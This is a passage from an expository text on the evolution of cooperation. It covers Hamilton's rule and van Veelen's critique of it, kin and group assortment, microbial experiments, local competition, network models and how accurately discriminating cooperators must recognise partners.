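Hamilton's rule is correct in every row. The game's payoffs stay the same, but the "cost" rises by a third and the "benefit" falls, so someone who measured b and c when cooperators were rare would wrongly expect cooperators to take over.

Other researchers define b and c beforehand, as what one act would change if all else stayed the same. Under that definition the rule can fail. In the temptation game, a cooperator facing a defector loses 1 and gives 4, so when r = 0.3, rb = 1.2, which is more than c = 1. Cooperators still cannot invade, because they need an r above 1/3.

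Some of the dispute comes from these two definitions. Van Veelen quotes a claim from a 2010 paper that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds" and one from a 2011 paper that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection. Each claim is defensible under its own definition of b and c. *The inclusive fitness controversy* adds that the regression form covers all natural selection, including cases where r is zero, and that it is so abstract that people can still argue over what it explains.

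### Van Veelen's family of rules

Van Veelen grants that the regression form always gives the right direction of change, but so do countless other rules. Any formula for w can go into the Price equation if it contains a constant and a term for the individual's own score, and if its coefficients come from least squares.

The simplest such formula leaves out the partner, and its rule is 0 > c. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.4, the fitted c is −0.2, so the rule correctly implies that cooperation spreads. But it also implies that helping benefits the helper by 0.2, when the helper in fact loses 1 and gains only because its partners tend to be helpers. Nobody would use this rule for a social trait, although it always gets the direction of selection right. Van Veelen argues that forcing a game with synergy into rb > c repeats the mistake with a slightly fuller formula. I see no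 weakness in this analogy as a reply to the claim that rb > c is special because it always holds.

 

A simulation with a non-social trait shows how a rule can be exact and still mislead. Van Veelen simulated 2,500 parents at each trait score p from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Parents had 1 + p offspring on average in the linear case and 1 + p² in the quadratic case. Van Veelen then fitted both a straight line and a curve with a squared term to each set of offspring.

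| Average offspring | Fitted formula | Coefficient of p | Coefficient of p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + p | straight line | 0.982 | none |
| 1 + p | curve | 0.998 | −0.016 |
| 1 + p² | curve | 0.040 | 0.944 |
| 1 + p² | straight line | 0.984 | none |

All four fits reproduce the change in the average score exactly. Including an unnecessary squared term does little harm, since its coefficient comes out near zero. Omitting one that is needed matters more. In the last row, the fit gives a linear effect of almost 1 when the true linear effect is zero. That figure also depends on how the parents' scores were distributed. If they had been spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the slope would have been about 0.5.

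The general version of the rule allows for as many terms as the case requires:

Σ r_kl b_kl > c, with r_kl = Cov(p, p^k q^l)/Var(p).

Here b_kl is the effect on fitness of the individual's own score to the power k times its partner's score to the power l. With no such terms, the rule is the one for non-social traits. With only b₀₁, the effect of the partner's score, it is Hamilton's rule. Adding b₁₁, the effect of the two scores' product, gives Queller's rule. Van Veelen chooses among them by checking whether the coefficients stay constant as the population changes. A theorist who has written down the payoffs already knows which terms belong, but a field biologist has to find out with ordinary statistical tests.

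On this view, testing whether Hamilton's rule holds makes no sense, because the regression form of the rule cannot fail. Van Veelen raises this objection to all twelve studies in a 2014 review of such tests, and proposes that biologists instead measure how fitness depends on behaviour.

Fitting Hamilton's rule to experiments is hard to do well when benefits do not simply add. In 2010, Smith, Van Dyken and Zee added higher-order terms to the rule to fit their results with *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that cooperates in large groups. Van Veelen objects that they estimated more coefficients than averages from six frequencies can support, and that most of the curvature disappears if one measures growth rates instead of total offspring. Plotted against the frequency of cooperators, the growth rates of cooperators and cheaters form nearly straight lines that are not parallel. The cooperators'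 lead therefore still changes with their frequency, which the simple rule does not capture.

Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, is a sympathetic reader who had co-written an earlier critique of the regression form. Allen welcomes the framework but points out a limit it shares with the older regression method. Both start from data in which the change in the trait is already known, so neither predicts it. Van Veelen's version offers coefficients that describe the interaction. In Allen's example, help does the most good in moderate amounts, and a squared term would reveal the peak that a straight line through the data would hide. The limit on prediction applies to fitting past data. If the payoffs and r are known in advance, Queller's condition does predict, as the thresholds in the temptation and risk games show.

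### The case for keeping two terms

In the published reviews of van Veelen's paper, one anonymous reviewer rejected the whole project. The reviewer wrote that Hamilton's rule is already "fully general and exact", so van Veelen was improving the fit of a result that had no error. Van Veelen replied that he says repeatedly in the paper that the rule is general in this sense, and that the other rules are too. The rule's generality therefore does not show which rule describes the interaction best.

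François Rousset had made a more technical defence in 2015. He argued that the fitted line is not misspecified even when there is synergy, because its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with p and q. Van Veelen answers that least squares guarantees this for every formula, including the one that ignores partners. In a game with synergy, the errors are still correlated with the product of p and q, the term the line leaves out.

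A better defence is that the rule is meant for evolution by small steps, which Wild and West argue is how adaptation usually proceeds. Replying to different critics, they accept that b and c may depend on the population's average behaviour, and they treat both as marginal effects, the results of behaving slightly differently from everyone else. The synergy between two unusual individuals is then negligible, because it depends on the product of two small differences.

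The temptation game illustrates the point if individuals can cooperate some of the time. Suppose everyone cooperates with probability x, and a few relatives cooperate slightly more often. The marginal cost c is then 1 + x and the marginal benefit b is 4 − x, so more cooperation is favoured if r(4 − x) > 1 + x. With r = 0.4, x moves towards about 0.43. For this kind of trait, biologists can still use the two-term rule to tell whether selection favours more or less cooperation, provided that they recalculate b and c as x changes.

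It is less suited to all-or-nothing types. Wild and West handle these by dividing the synergy equally between actor and recipient. Without their terms for local competition, the condition for cooperators to be the more common type in the long run is

r(b + d/2) > c − d/2.

This is Queller's condition with x set to one half. In the risk game it gives a threshold of about 0.35, which lies between the thresholds for stability and invasion but can't be used to work out either. A biologist who wants to know how cooperation began needs the version in which x can vary.

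### Preferences under assortment

The individuals in these models follow fixed habits. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, let selection act on preferences instead. People choose whatever they like best, but the material payoff of their choices determines how their preferences spread. Write π(x, y) for the payoff from doing x when the partner does y. The preferences that resist invasion are those of someone who maximises

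(1 − r)π(x, y) + rπ(x, x).

Alger and Weibull use the name *homo moralis* for a person who values a weighted average of two payoffs, the one they actually get and the one they would get if their partner acted as they do. A weight of zero on the second payoff gives the self-interested *homo oeconomicus*. A weight of one gives *homo kantiensis*, named after Kant's principle of acting only as one could want everyone to act. The stable weight on the second payoff equals the index of assortment.

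The reason is that a rare mutant doing x among residents doing y meets another mutant with probability r and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is the expression above. Residents who maximise that expression already take the best action available to a mutant, so a mutant that acts differently earns less.

Such a person helps in the donation game if rb > c. In a prisoner's dilemma with only two moves, they cooperate with a known defector if r > (P − S)/(R − S), and with a known cooperator if r > (T − R)/(T − P). These are the thresholds for invasion and stability. Alger and Weibull also let people randomise. Their *homo moralis* then always defects in the temptation game if r is at most 1/4, always cooperates if r is at least 2/3, and cooperates about 43 per cent of the time at r = 0.4, as in the small-steps calculation.

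The result rests on several assumptions:

- The population is large, and people meet in pairs for an interaction in which both have the same options and payoffs.
- Nobody can see a partner's preferences, though people act as if they knew how common each type is among the partners they meet.
- Each type does what is best by its own preferences, given what the others do.
- People do not choose their partners, and the index of assortment approaches a fixed value r as mutants become rare.
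- The stable type has a single best response to what the residents do.

The theorem also explains conduct better than motives. It shows that *homo moralis* with the right weight resists mutants who behave differently, but people who act the same way for other reasons earn just as much. It also doesn't guarantee that a few *homo moralis* could spread through a population with other preferences, so it better explains how this morality might last than how it might begin.

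Self-interest survives if r is zero or if the partner's action doesn't affect one's payoff. It is generally unstable if r is positive, the partner's action matters and one's own action has diminishing returns. These results depend heavily on preferences being hidden. Earlier models in which people could see each other's preferences usually favoured something other than self-interest, even under random matching, because a partner who knows what someone wants can respond to it.

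## Assortment without recognition: families, limited dispersal and movement

So far, the index of assortment has been a number the theorist sets. In nature, something has to bring cooperators together. Shared nests, short dispersal and some ways of moving around all do this, even if no individual can tell a cooperator from a defector or a sister from a stranger.

### Families

A chick that gives way to whoever shares its nest does not need to recognize its siblings. Suppose it carries one copy of a rare allele for helping, inherited from one parent. Because the allele is rare, that parent almost certainly has only one copy and the other parent has none. The carrier parent passes the allele to each offspring with probability 1/2, so a full sibling of the chick has a 1/2 chance of carrying it, while a sibling of a non-carrier has almost no chance. The difference between the two chances is r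 = 1/2.

The same value holds at any frequency x of cooperators in a simpler model of inheritance. Bergstrom (2002) uses this model for both genes and imitation in *Evolution of Social Behavior*. Each child takes its behaviour from one parent at random. Half the time, two siblings take it from the same parent and therefore match. Otherwise, they are no more alike than strangers, provided that parents pair at random. A cooperator's sibling therefore cooperates with probability 1/2 + x/2, and a defector's sibling with probability x/2.

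For half-siblings r is 1/4, and for first cousins it is 1/8. These fractions explain the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark, which Nowak quotes, about jumping into a river for "two brothers or eight cousins". With b = 3 and c = 1, helping full siblings spreads and helping half-siblings does not. If some of the chicks in a nest are unrelated, r falls in proportion, and indiscriminate help spreads only if more than two thirds of a chick's nestmates are full siblings. A chick could do better by recognising its kin and helping only them, which would be discrimination.

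### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Cooperators can also be unevenly spread over groups that are not families. For example, one group of ten might have nine cooperators and another group of ten only one. Each individual plays the donation game within its own group, and its number of offspring is two plus its average payoff.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
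| Cooperators at the start | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 3.67 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Offspring per defector | 5 | 2.33 | 2.6 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 33 of 38 | 1 of 22 | 34 of 60 |
| Cooperators' share | 90% to 87% | 10% to 5% | 50% to 57% |

Defectors do better in both groups, yet cooperators gain overall because the first group grows much faster. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* (2020) separates the effect of growth differences between groups from the effect of competition within them, using a decomposition like the Price equation's. In our example, the difference in growth between the groups adds 10.7 percentage points to the cooperators' share, and their losses within the groups subtract 4.

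The rule rb > c gives the same answer. Eight in ten of a cooperator's companions cooperate, compared with two in ten of a defector's, so r = 0.6. If the groups had started with eight and two cooperators, r would have been 0.29, below the required one third, and the cooperators' share would have fallen to 49 per cent.

If the two groups kept growing without mixing, the cooperators' overall share would peak at about 68 per cent after four generations and drop below half by the eighth, as defectors took over the first group from within. To keep the gain, the groups have to dissolve and form again in time, and the new groups have to be uneven too.

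Drawing members at random does not achieve this immediately, since r is then zero. Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated random groups of two to ten founders that reproduced in isolation, with occasional mutations. The altruists' share always fell at first, but for some parameter values it then rose above its original level before declining for good. Altruism could therefore survive only if the groups mixed again during a certain span of generations, which was wider for smaller groups and for higher ratios of benefit to cost.

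The recovery is possible because a group that reproduces in isolation comes to consist of relatives, so its members no longer meet at random, even though its founders did. If the group descends equally from N random founders, two members share a founder with probability 1/N, and r among them is about 1/N.

#### Maynard Smith's haystacks

John Maynard Smith gave the first formal model of this kind in 1964. In the model, mice are either timid (the cooperators) or aggressive. Two mice from a mixed population settle in each haystack in a meadow, and their descendants breed there until harvest, when all the mice scatter and new pairs settle new haystacks. The aggressive line eliminates the timid one in a mixed haystack, but a haystack with only timid mice produces 1 + K times as many mice as any other.

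Suppose an ordinary haystack yields 20 mice. An aggressive founder leaves 20 descendants if its co-founder is timid and 10 if it is aggressive. A timid founder leaves 10(1 + K) descendants with a timid co-founder and none with an aggressive one. If a share x of the mice are timid, timid mice leave more descendants on average than aggressive ones when xK > 1. With K = 2, timid mice take over if they start as more than half of the population and die out if they start as less than half. With K less than 1, they always die out.

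Bergstrom concludes from such models that only defectors last if founders meet at random and their numbers of descendants follow the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can survive if the groups stay together long enough that the founders' payoffs no longer form a prisoner's dilemma. A defector that settles among cooperators does well at first, but its descendants end up surrounded by one another. In 1976 Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel proved that in sufficiently long-lived groups, a population made up entirely of cooperators is stable, and so is one made up entirely of defectors.

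Cooperation can also evolve without groups dissolving, if they compete as wholes. In a model that Nowak reviews, a group splits in two when it reaches a maximum size n, and another group dies out to make room. With m groups, weak selection and rare splits, cooperation can evolve if b/c > 1 + n/m. For twenty groups of at most ten members, this means the benefit has to be more than 1.5 times the cost.

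### Small founding groups in the laboratory

In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) produced the effect in bacteria. They engineered two strains of *Escherichia coli*, only one of which makes a signalling molecule. The molecule passes freely between cells and switches on resistance to an antibiotic, so producers help every cell around them. A fluorescent protein marked the producers.

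The researchers grew mixtures with different shares of producers in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. The share of producers did not rise in any mixture, and usually fell, but the mixtures with more producers grew larger. When the researchers pooled ten mixtures, the overall share of producers had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points across 19 trials.

The experimenters had chosen the mixtures in that test, but they then left the composition to chance by diluting the bacteria until each of 288 wells received only two or three founding cells on average. After the bacteria had grown, they pooled the wells, diluted again and repeated the cycle. Producers rose from 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent in five rounds. If all lines grow equally, an average of 2.5 founders means that a founder's own line makes up about 37 per cent of its well, which gives an r of roughly 0.37. With 20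 founders, r would be about 0.05.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to bacteria elsewhere. Producers made up 10 per cent of the starting population, so the experiment did not test whether a handful could invade. The researchers also stopped the growth before the cultures reached their maximum density. If cultures do reach it, mixtures with few producers catch up in size and the effect disappears.

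Outside the laboratory, something would also have to dilute the populations. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (2017) suggests that population collapse could do this. The engineered bacteria in the study die if their shared product runs out, so populations collapse when non-producers spread. The small groups of survivors vary in composition by chance, so some of the new populations consist mostly of producers.

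Even suicidal help can evolve when few enough cells found each group. In *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025), cooperating *E. coli* burst when they meet an antibiotic and release an enzyme that breaks it down. Selection favoured this strain over one that released no enzyme when groups began with one or two cells. The cooperators that survive near a burst cell are mostly close copies of it.

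#### Social amoebae

The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* faces a similar choice in nature. When food runs out, some 10,000 cells gather into a slug that crawls to a suitable spot. About a fifth of them die to form a stalk, and the rest climb it and become spores. A cell that avoids becoming part of the stalk benefits from it while others die to form it.

Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) describes how Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and their colleagues tested the effects of low relatedness. They started 24 lines of amoebae from a single cell. In each of 30 rounds, they spread about a million spores together on a fresh plate, so that new mutants mixed with the rest. They then combined the evolved amoebae with their ancestor. According to slides by Strassmann, the descendants in 18 of the 24 lines cheated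 the ancestor to a statistically significant extent. About a third of the evolved clones could no longer form a fruiting body on their own. The team had found no such clones among more than 2,000 from the wild, where the cells in a fruiting body are usually close kin.

A second experiment measured how often these mutants arise. The researchers grew 90 lines for almost a thousand generations, passing on a single random cell each time so that selection had little effect. No line lost the ability to fruit in these roughly 90,000 generations, which puts the mutation rate below about one in 30,000 per generation with 95 per cent confidence. The researchers calculated from their estimate that a colony starting from one cell could grow to the size of a blue whale before cheats became a problem.

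The whale example is a calculation, and the 90 lines were not used to test whether high relatedness keeps cheats down under selection. *Does high relatedness promote cheaterfree multicellularity* reports a more direct comparison in the same species. Researchers varied the growth and dispersal of clones, and cheats spread when relatedness was low but not when it was high.

### When neighbours are also competitors

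In these experiments the descendants of successful groups could settle elsewhere. Animals and plants that settle near their birthplace have relatives as neighbours, but they also compete with those relatives for food and space. If I help a neighbour raise more young, they may displace the young of my other relatives. Peter Taylor calculated in 1992 that, in a simple life cycle, this loss cancels the advantage of helping kin.

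Taylor's population lives on many patches, each with room for N adults. The adults help others on their patch, produce many young and die. Each juvenile stays or moves to a random distant patch, and the juveniles on each patch then compete for its N places. Suppose N is 5 and nine in ten juveniles stay.

The probability that two neighbours were both born on their patch is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they were, each one's parent was drawn at random from the same five adults, so they may share a parent. The average relatedness between two adults drawn this way, counting an adult drawn twice, is 0.57. Relatedness between neighbours is therefore 0.81 × 0.57 = 0.46. With b = 3 and c = 1, rb is 1.38, which is greater than c, so Hamilton's rule seems to favour helping.

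But each act of help adds two young to the patch's output, and the number of places is fixed. An extra juvenile competes with another from the same patch if both stay at home, which again has probability 0.81. The helper's relatedness to the young that lose out is again 0.57 on average. The expected loss is 2 × 0.81 × 0.57 = 0.92, and the total effect of helping is −1 + 1.38 − 0.92 = −0.54.

The cancellation is exact because the same number, 0.46, measures how closely the helper is related to its neighbours and how much the extra young cost its kin. In symbols the total is

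−c + rb − r(b − c) = −c(1 − r).

The benefit b cancels out, as it did under random meeting. Less dispersal raises both relatedness and local competition, so helping fails to evolve at any dispersal rate above zero.

#### Breaking the cancellation

The result depends on the life cycle. If half the adults survive each breeding season, neighbours in our example have a relatedness of 0.57, while the corresponding figure for competition among the young is 0.53. Taylor and Andrew Irwin showed in 2000 that overlapping generations can favour help that gives the recipient more offspring. The advantage in our example is small, since b would have to be about 12 times c for such help to be favoured.

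Separating help from competition has a larger effect. If siblings help each other in the nest and then scatter across the whole population, their extra offspring displace strangers and the ordinary rule rb > c applies. Relatives that disperse as a group can stay together and still compete mainly with strangers. Local competition also weakens if help lets a patch support more individuals, because the extra young then displace fewer others.

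Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested relatedness and local competition separately in 2004. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which releases molecules called siderophores that bind iron and make it available to any cell nearby. A mutant that makes none grows faster than producers when iron is plentiful. When iron is scarce, it grows poorly alone but well beside producers. Producers form green colonies and the mutants form white ones, so the two are easy to count.

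Each population occupied 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of the two types. The researchers started each tube with one clone for high relatedness and two for low relatedness. For global competition, they mixed the contents of all the tubes before picking the next founders, so more productive tubes contributed more founders. For local competition, they took the same number of founders from every tube. They ran each of the four combinations four times, for six transfers, or about 42 generations.

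The producers' share rose significantly only when relatedness was high and competition was global. It fell significantly in two of the other three treatments and did not change significantly in the third. Relatedness made less difference when competition was local, as theory predicted. Relatedness, the scale of competition and their interaction explained 94 per cent of the variation in the producers' final share. The local treatment was extreme because it gave a productive tube no advantage. Competition in natural populations probably falls somewhere between the local and global treatments.

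Soil is a less controlled setting. In *Siderophore cooperation of the bacterium Pseudomonas fluorescens in soil*, Luján, Gómez and Buckling (2015) found that bacteria that did not produce siderophores could invade a population of producers in compost but not displace it. These non-producers did better when the researchers shook the soil in water, as one would expect if the soil's structure normally keeps much of the benefit near the producers.

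### Fixed networks

The same competition decides whether cooperation spreads on a network. Suppose everyone has k neighbours and a cooperator pays c to help each of them, or kc altogether. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2006 that selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

When the benefit of cooperating is three times its cost, cooperators do well on a ring, where each individual has two neighbours (k = 2), but not on a square grid, where each has four (k = 4).

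Here "favours" means that a single cooperator's type takes over the population more often than it would by chance alone. The rule also assumes that the network is much larger than k and that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction. Above all, it assumes that individuals die at random and that each one's neighbours then compete for the empty place, with higher payoffs improving their chances.

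We can see where k comes from by comparing a cooperator and a defector competing for the same empty place. Because offspring settle next to their parents, neighbours tend to be alike, and the index of assortment between them is 1/(k − 1). Each competitor has k − 1 neighbours besides the empty place, so the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It therefore gains b more than the defector from the help it receives, but loses kc by giving help.

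If the order is reversed, individuals across the whole population compete to reproduce, and each new offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. The cooperators' share then changes only where a cooperator and a defector are next to each other. There, the defector has a cooperator beside it and the cooperator has a defector, which cancels the cooperator's average lead of one helper and leaves its payoff kc below the defector's. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, prove that under this order selection never favours cooperation on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, however the cooperators are arranged at the start.

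The number of neighbours, k, can also be misleading when some ties matter more than others. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces k with an "effective degree" for networks in which ties differ in strength but add up to the same total for everyone. Someone with a hundred acquaintances who spends nearly all their time with two of them has few effective neighbours.

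Results also depend on how individuals copy one another. Bergstrom describes a model by Eshel, Larry Samuelson and Avner Shaked in which people on a circle imitate successful neighbours and occasionally change strategy at random. As these random changes become very rare, at least 60 per cent of the population cooperates in every arrangement that persists. A short string of cooperators can grow, while pockets of defectors that lie too close together destroy one another. In Smaldino's grid, where clusters of cooperators expanded, individuals also copied their most successful neighbour. Clustering can support cooperation in such models, but the rule b/c > k does not apply to them in general.

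### Moving without recognising anyone

Random movement broke up the clusters on Smaldino's grid. But movement can create clusters if individuals move in response to their surroundings, even when cooperators and defectors follow the same rule and cannot identify each other.

John Pepper and Barbara Smuts modelled foragers that feed on plants growing in patches. Restrained foragers leave enough of a plant for it to regrow, and greedy ones eat nearly all of it. Both kinds move on when food nearby is poor. Greedy foragers soon have to leave the patches they strip, whereas restrained ones can stay where their companions are also restrained. Moving in response to the state of the plants therefore sorts the foragers by type. When the plants grow evenly everywhere instead of in patches, greedy foragers can keep moving into fresh food and the sorting fails.

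Athena Aktipis's Walk Away rule applies this idea to social surroundings. *Principles of cooperation across systems* gives the rule as "stay if things are good, otherwise leave", which requires an individual to notice only how well it is doing. Suppose pairs of cooperators stay together for ten rounds on average, any pair containing a defector separates after one, and everyone who leaves finds a new partner at random. If half the population cooperates, cooperators have a cooperating partner 76 per cent of the time and defectors 24 per cent, so r is 0.52.

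When only one in a hundred individuals cooperates, the same rule gives an r of only 0.08, because cooperators rarely find each other. To raise r to the required third, pairs of cooperators would have to last nearly 80 rounds. Walking away can help a few cooperators spread if good partnerships last long enough, but it works far better once cooperators are fairly common. Individuals also need somewhere else to go, and must not lose too much by leaving.

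In *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (2017), Joshi, Couzin and colleagues simulated moving groups that constantly merged and split. Individuals inherited a tendency to cooperate and a separate tendency to stay close to others, both of which directly lowered their own payoff. They had no information about each other's traits or payoffs. Cooperators evolved a stronger tendency to stay close to others than defectors did, so they ended up together. This sorting did not keep defectors out permanently, and cooperation rose and fell in cycles as selection within groups opposed selection between them.

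Whether people sort themselves this way is less clear. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2015) reports an experiment in which volunteers played a prisoner's dilemma on a partly empty grid and could move short distances. Mobility did not raise cooperation. People in an experiment can change their behaviour as well as their position, whereas a cooperator in the models is still a cooperator after it moves away from defectors.

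### Can cooperation manage with almost no assortment?

Doncaster, Jackson and Watson, in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* (2013), argue that biologists have overestimated how much assortment cooperators need. Models usually give two defectors a payoff of zero, as though they had left each other alone. In a crowded environment, defectors may compete and both lose. If each loses d, defecting becomes less attractive and cooperators can invade if

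rb > c − d.

This version applies when competition makes individuals hold back, for instance by retreating from a conflict or having fewer young. As d approaches c, the required r approaches zero. If d exceeds c, cooperators can invade without any assortment, but Doncaster and colleagues do not call this altruism. They compare the cooperator to a host and the defector to a parasite.

The algebra is right and agrees with the invasion threshold for general two-player games. But selection compares cooperating with defecting, and a cooperator that faces a defector does only c − d worse than another defector would. With c = 1 and d = 0.9, that difference is 0.1. An act can therefore lower an individual's payoff a lot compared with not interacting, but only a little compared with defecting. The result shows that cooperation needs little assortment when cooperators do only slightly worse than defectors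 would in their place, which Hamilton's rule already implied.

The threshold also depends on who escapes the competition. The formula assumes that a cooperator facing a defector loses only c. If everyone lost 0.9 to competition, whoever they met, the threshold would return to one third. Doncaster and colleagues consider subtracting such a constant and accept that the part of the cost due to helping would then follow the ordinary rule. They keep their formulation because they doubt that anyone can separate the cost of helping from the cost of competition. That is a fair point about measurement, but assortment remains just as important for the part due to helping.

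Even with these payoffs, a low threshold for invasion does not ensure that cooperators take over the whole population. The cost d arises only when two defectors meet, so it matters less as cooperators spread. With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds for invasion and for complete takeover diverge as d increases.

| Loss d when two defectors meet | r needed to invade | r needed to keep defectors out |
|---|---|---|
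| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

At d = 0.9 and r = 0.05, cooperators invade but level off at about 6 per cent of the population.

Defectors may also harm each other directly, for example by pushing into each other's territory. Doncaster and colleagues give the condition for that case as r(b + d) > c. Even with d = 0.9, r must exceed 0.26, so considerable assortment is still necessary.

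Doncaster and colleagues knew of no explicit test of how often helping spares an animal the fitness it would otherwise lose to competition. They point to African wild dogs, whose individual fitness rises more steeply with group size where competitors are dense. This fits their argument, but it would also fit if cooperating simply brought more benefit when rivals are near.

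## How accurate recognition must be, and why rare discriminators fail alone

Foragers that leave depleted patches and individuals that leave bad partners sort themselves without knowing who cooperates. A cooperator can also limit its losses by discriminating, but it will sometimes judge wrongly, and its error rates determine whether it can spread without assortment.

### Hits and false alarms

A discriminator is a cooperator that helps only the partners it judges to be cooperators. It helps a fellow discriminator with probability h, the hit rate, and mistakenly helps a defector with probability f, the false-alarm rate. With h = 0.9, f = 0.1 and our usual b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoffs per meeting are:

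| | Partner discriminates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A discriminator earns | h(b − c) = 1.8 | −fc = −0.1 |
| A defector earns | fb = 0.3 | 0 |

The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A defector who meets a discriminator gets help only by mistake and does much worse than another discriminator would. Defecting is still slightly better against a defector, so which strategy wins depends on which is already common.

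Suppose partners meet at random and discriminators make up a share x of the population. Then

f_C = xh(b − c) − (1 − x)fc and f_D = xfb.

Subtracting one from the other gives the discriminators' lead:

f_C − f_D = x(b − c)(h − f) − fc.

Discriminators increase if

x > cf / [(b − c)(h − f)].

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.1/1.6, or 6.25 per cent. Discriminators die out if their initial frequency is below this threshold and take over if it is above.

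Costs create this threshold only when f is above zero. If f is zero, a discriminator incurs c only when it meets another discriminator, and it gains on average from these meetings because b exceeds c. It neither gains nor loses when it meets a defector. A few discriminators among a million defectors would therefore do better than the defectors, however rarely the discriminators met one another.

False alarms matter so much because, as with Bergstrom's labels, most individuals who pass for cooperators are defectors when cooperators are rare. If one individual in a hundred is a discriminator, each discriminator gains 0.018 per meeting from other discriminators and loses 0.099 to defectors.

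A stricter standard would help discriminators get started. If they demanded such strong evidence that they helped only half of their fellow discriminators and one defector in a hundred, the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent. But in a population made up entirely of discriminators, the same standard would leave everyone earning 1 per meeting instead of 1.8, so a looser standard would be better once cooperation is established.

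### How a little assortment helps

Now add assortment, with index r. A rare discriminator meets its own kind with probability r and a defector otherwise, while the defectors around it earn almost nothing. It comes out ahead if rh(b − c) > (1 − r)fc, which rearranges to

r/(1 − r) > (f/h) × c/(b − c).

For our discriminators, r must exceed 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent. An unconditional cooperator has h = f = 1, so the condition reduces to rb > c and the threshold returns to one third. The ratio f/h therefore measures how much recognition reduces the assortment cooperators need. The thresholds below assume a hit rate of 0.9.

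| False-alarm rate f | Share needed if partners meet at random | Index r needed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any above 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 6.25% | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 22% |
| 0.9 | impossible | 33% |

In the last row, defectors pass for cooperators as often as cooperators do, as falsebeards can in genetic recognition. Recognition is then useless, and only assortment can help. Even before that point, discriminators cannot succeed under random meeting once f reaches 0.6, because they give to defectors by mistake so often that defectors do at least as well, even when discriminators are common. If examining partners reduces discriminators' fitness, all these thresholds rise further.

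Assortment too weak to let the first discriminators spread can still make the required share easier to reach. With f = 0.1, an r of 0.02 lowers that share from 6.25 to 4 per cent, and an r of 0.04 to 1.6 per cent.

### Recognising a partner by its conduct

Discriminators do not need a visible mark if they can judge partners by what they have done. In direct reciprocity, an individual bases its behaviour towards a partner on how that partner has treated it. An individual playing tit-for-tat, for example, has to help a stranger once to learn whether the stranger cooperates, so it gives unreturned help once to every defector it meets.

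Suppose that after each round the same two partners meet again with probability w = 0.9, which makes an average partnership last ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players then earn 20 each, while one that meets a defector loses 1. If a fraction p of a rare tit-for-tat player's partners are of its own kind, it does better than the surrounding defectors when

20p − (1 − p) > 0,

so p must exceed 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

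The formula for discriminators gives the same answer. Tit-for-tat helps its own kind in every round and helps a defector in one round out of ten on average, so h is 1 and f is 1 − w, or 0.1. The chance of meeting again has the same role in the formula as accuracy. If it falls to 0.5, the average partnership lasts two rounds, and one partner in five must be a fellow tit-for-tat player. Under random meeting with w = 0.9, tit-for-tat must make up more than 1/18 of the population.

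Robert Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton used this clustering argument in 1981 to explain how reciprocity could start among defectors. They used the payoffs of the temptation game, which happen to give the same threshold of 1/21. They also noticed that clustering does not help defectors invade a tit-for-tat population. Defectors earn nothing from each other and 3 from each tit-for-tat partner, whereas tit-for-tat players earn 20 from each other.

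Kinship could provide the first cluster. In Axelrod and Hamilton's account, genes for helping relatives spread first. Selection then favours individuals who stop helping when help is not returned, because a partner's failure to reciprocate suggests that the partner is not a relative. Reciprocity can later persist among strangers if they meet often enough.

Partners do not have to recognise each other as individuals if they always meet in the same place. Axelrod and Hamilton's example was the small fish that eat parasites off larger fish that could eat them. These partnerships occur on coasts and reefs, where the animals keep to fixed ranges, and seemed absent from the open sea.

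Small populations are a partial exception to the rule that lone reciprocators fail. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a single tit-for-tat mutant among 99 defectors a 0.013 probability of taking over, slightly above the 0.01 expected by chance alone. The calculation assumes partnerships so long that the first-round loss hardly matters, and the mutant still disappears about 99 per cent of the time.

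### Cooperators who stop discriminating

Once defectors are gone, discriminators rarely withhold help. An unconditional cooperator in a tit-for-tat population gives and receives help in every round, as the residents do. The two types therefore do equally well, and the share of unconditional cooperators rises and falls by chance.

Defectors begin to increase again once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 63 per cent of the population. Over an average partnership of ten rounds, a defector earns 3 from a tit-for-tat player and 30 from an unconditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators each earn 20, whichever of the two types they meet.

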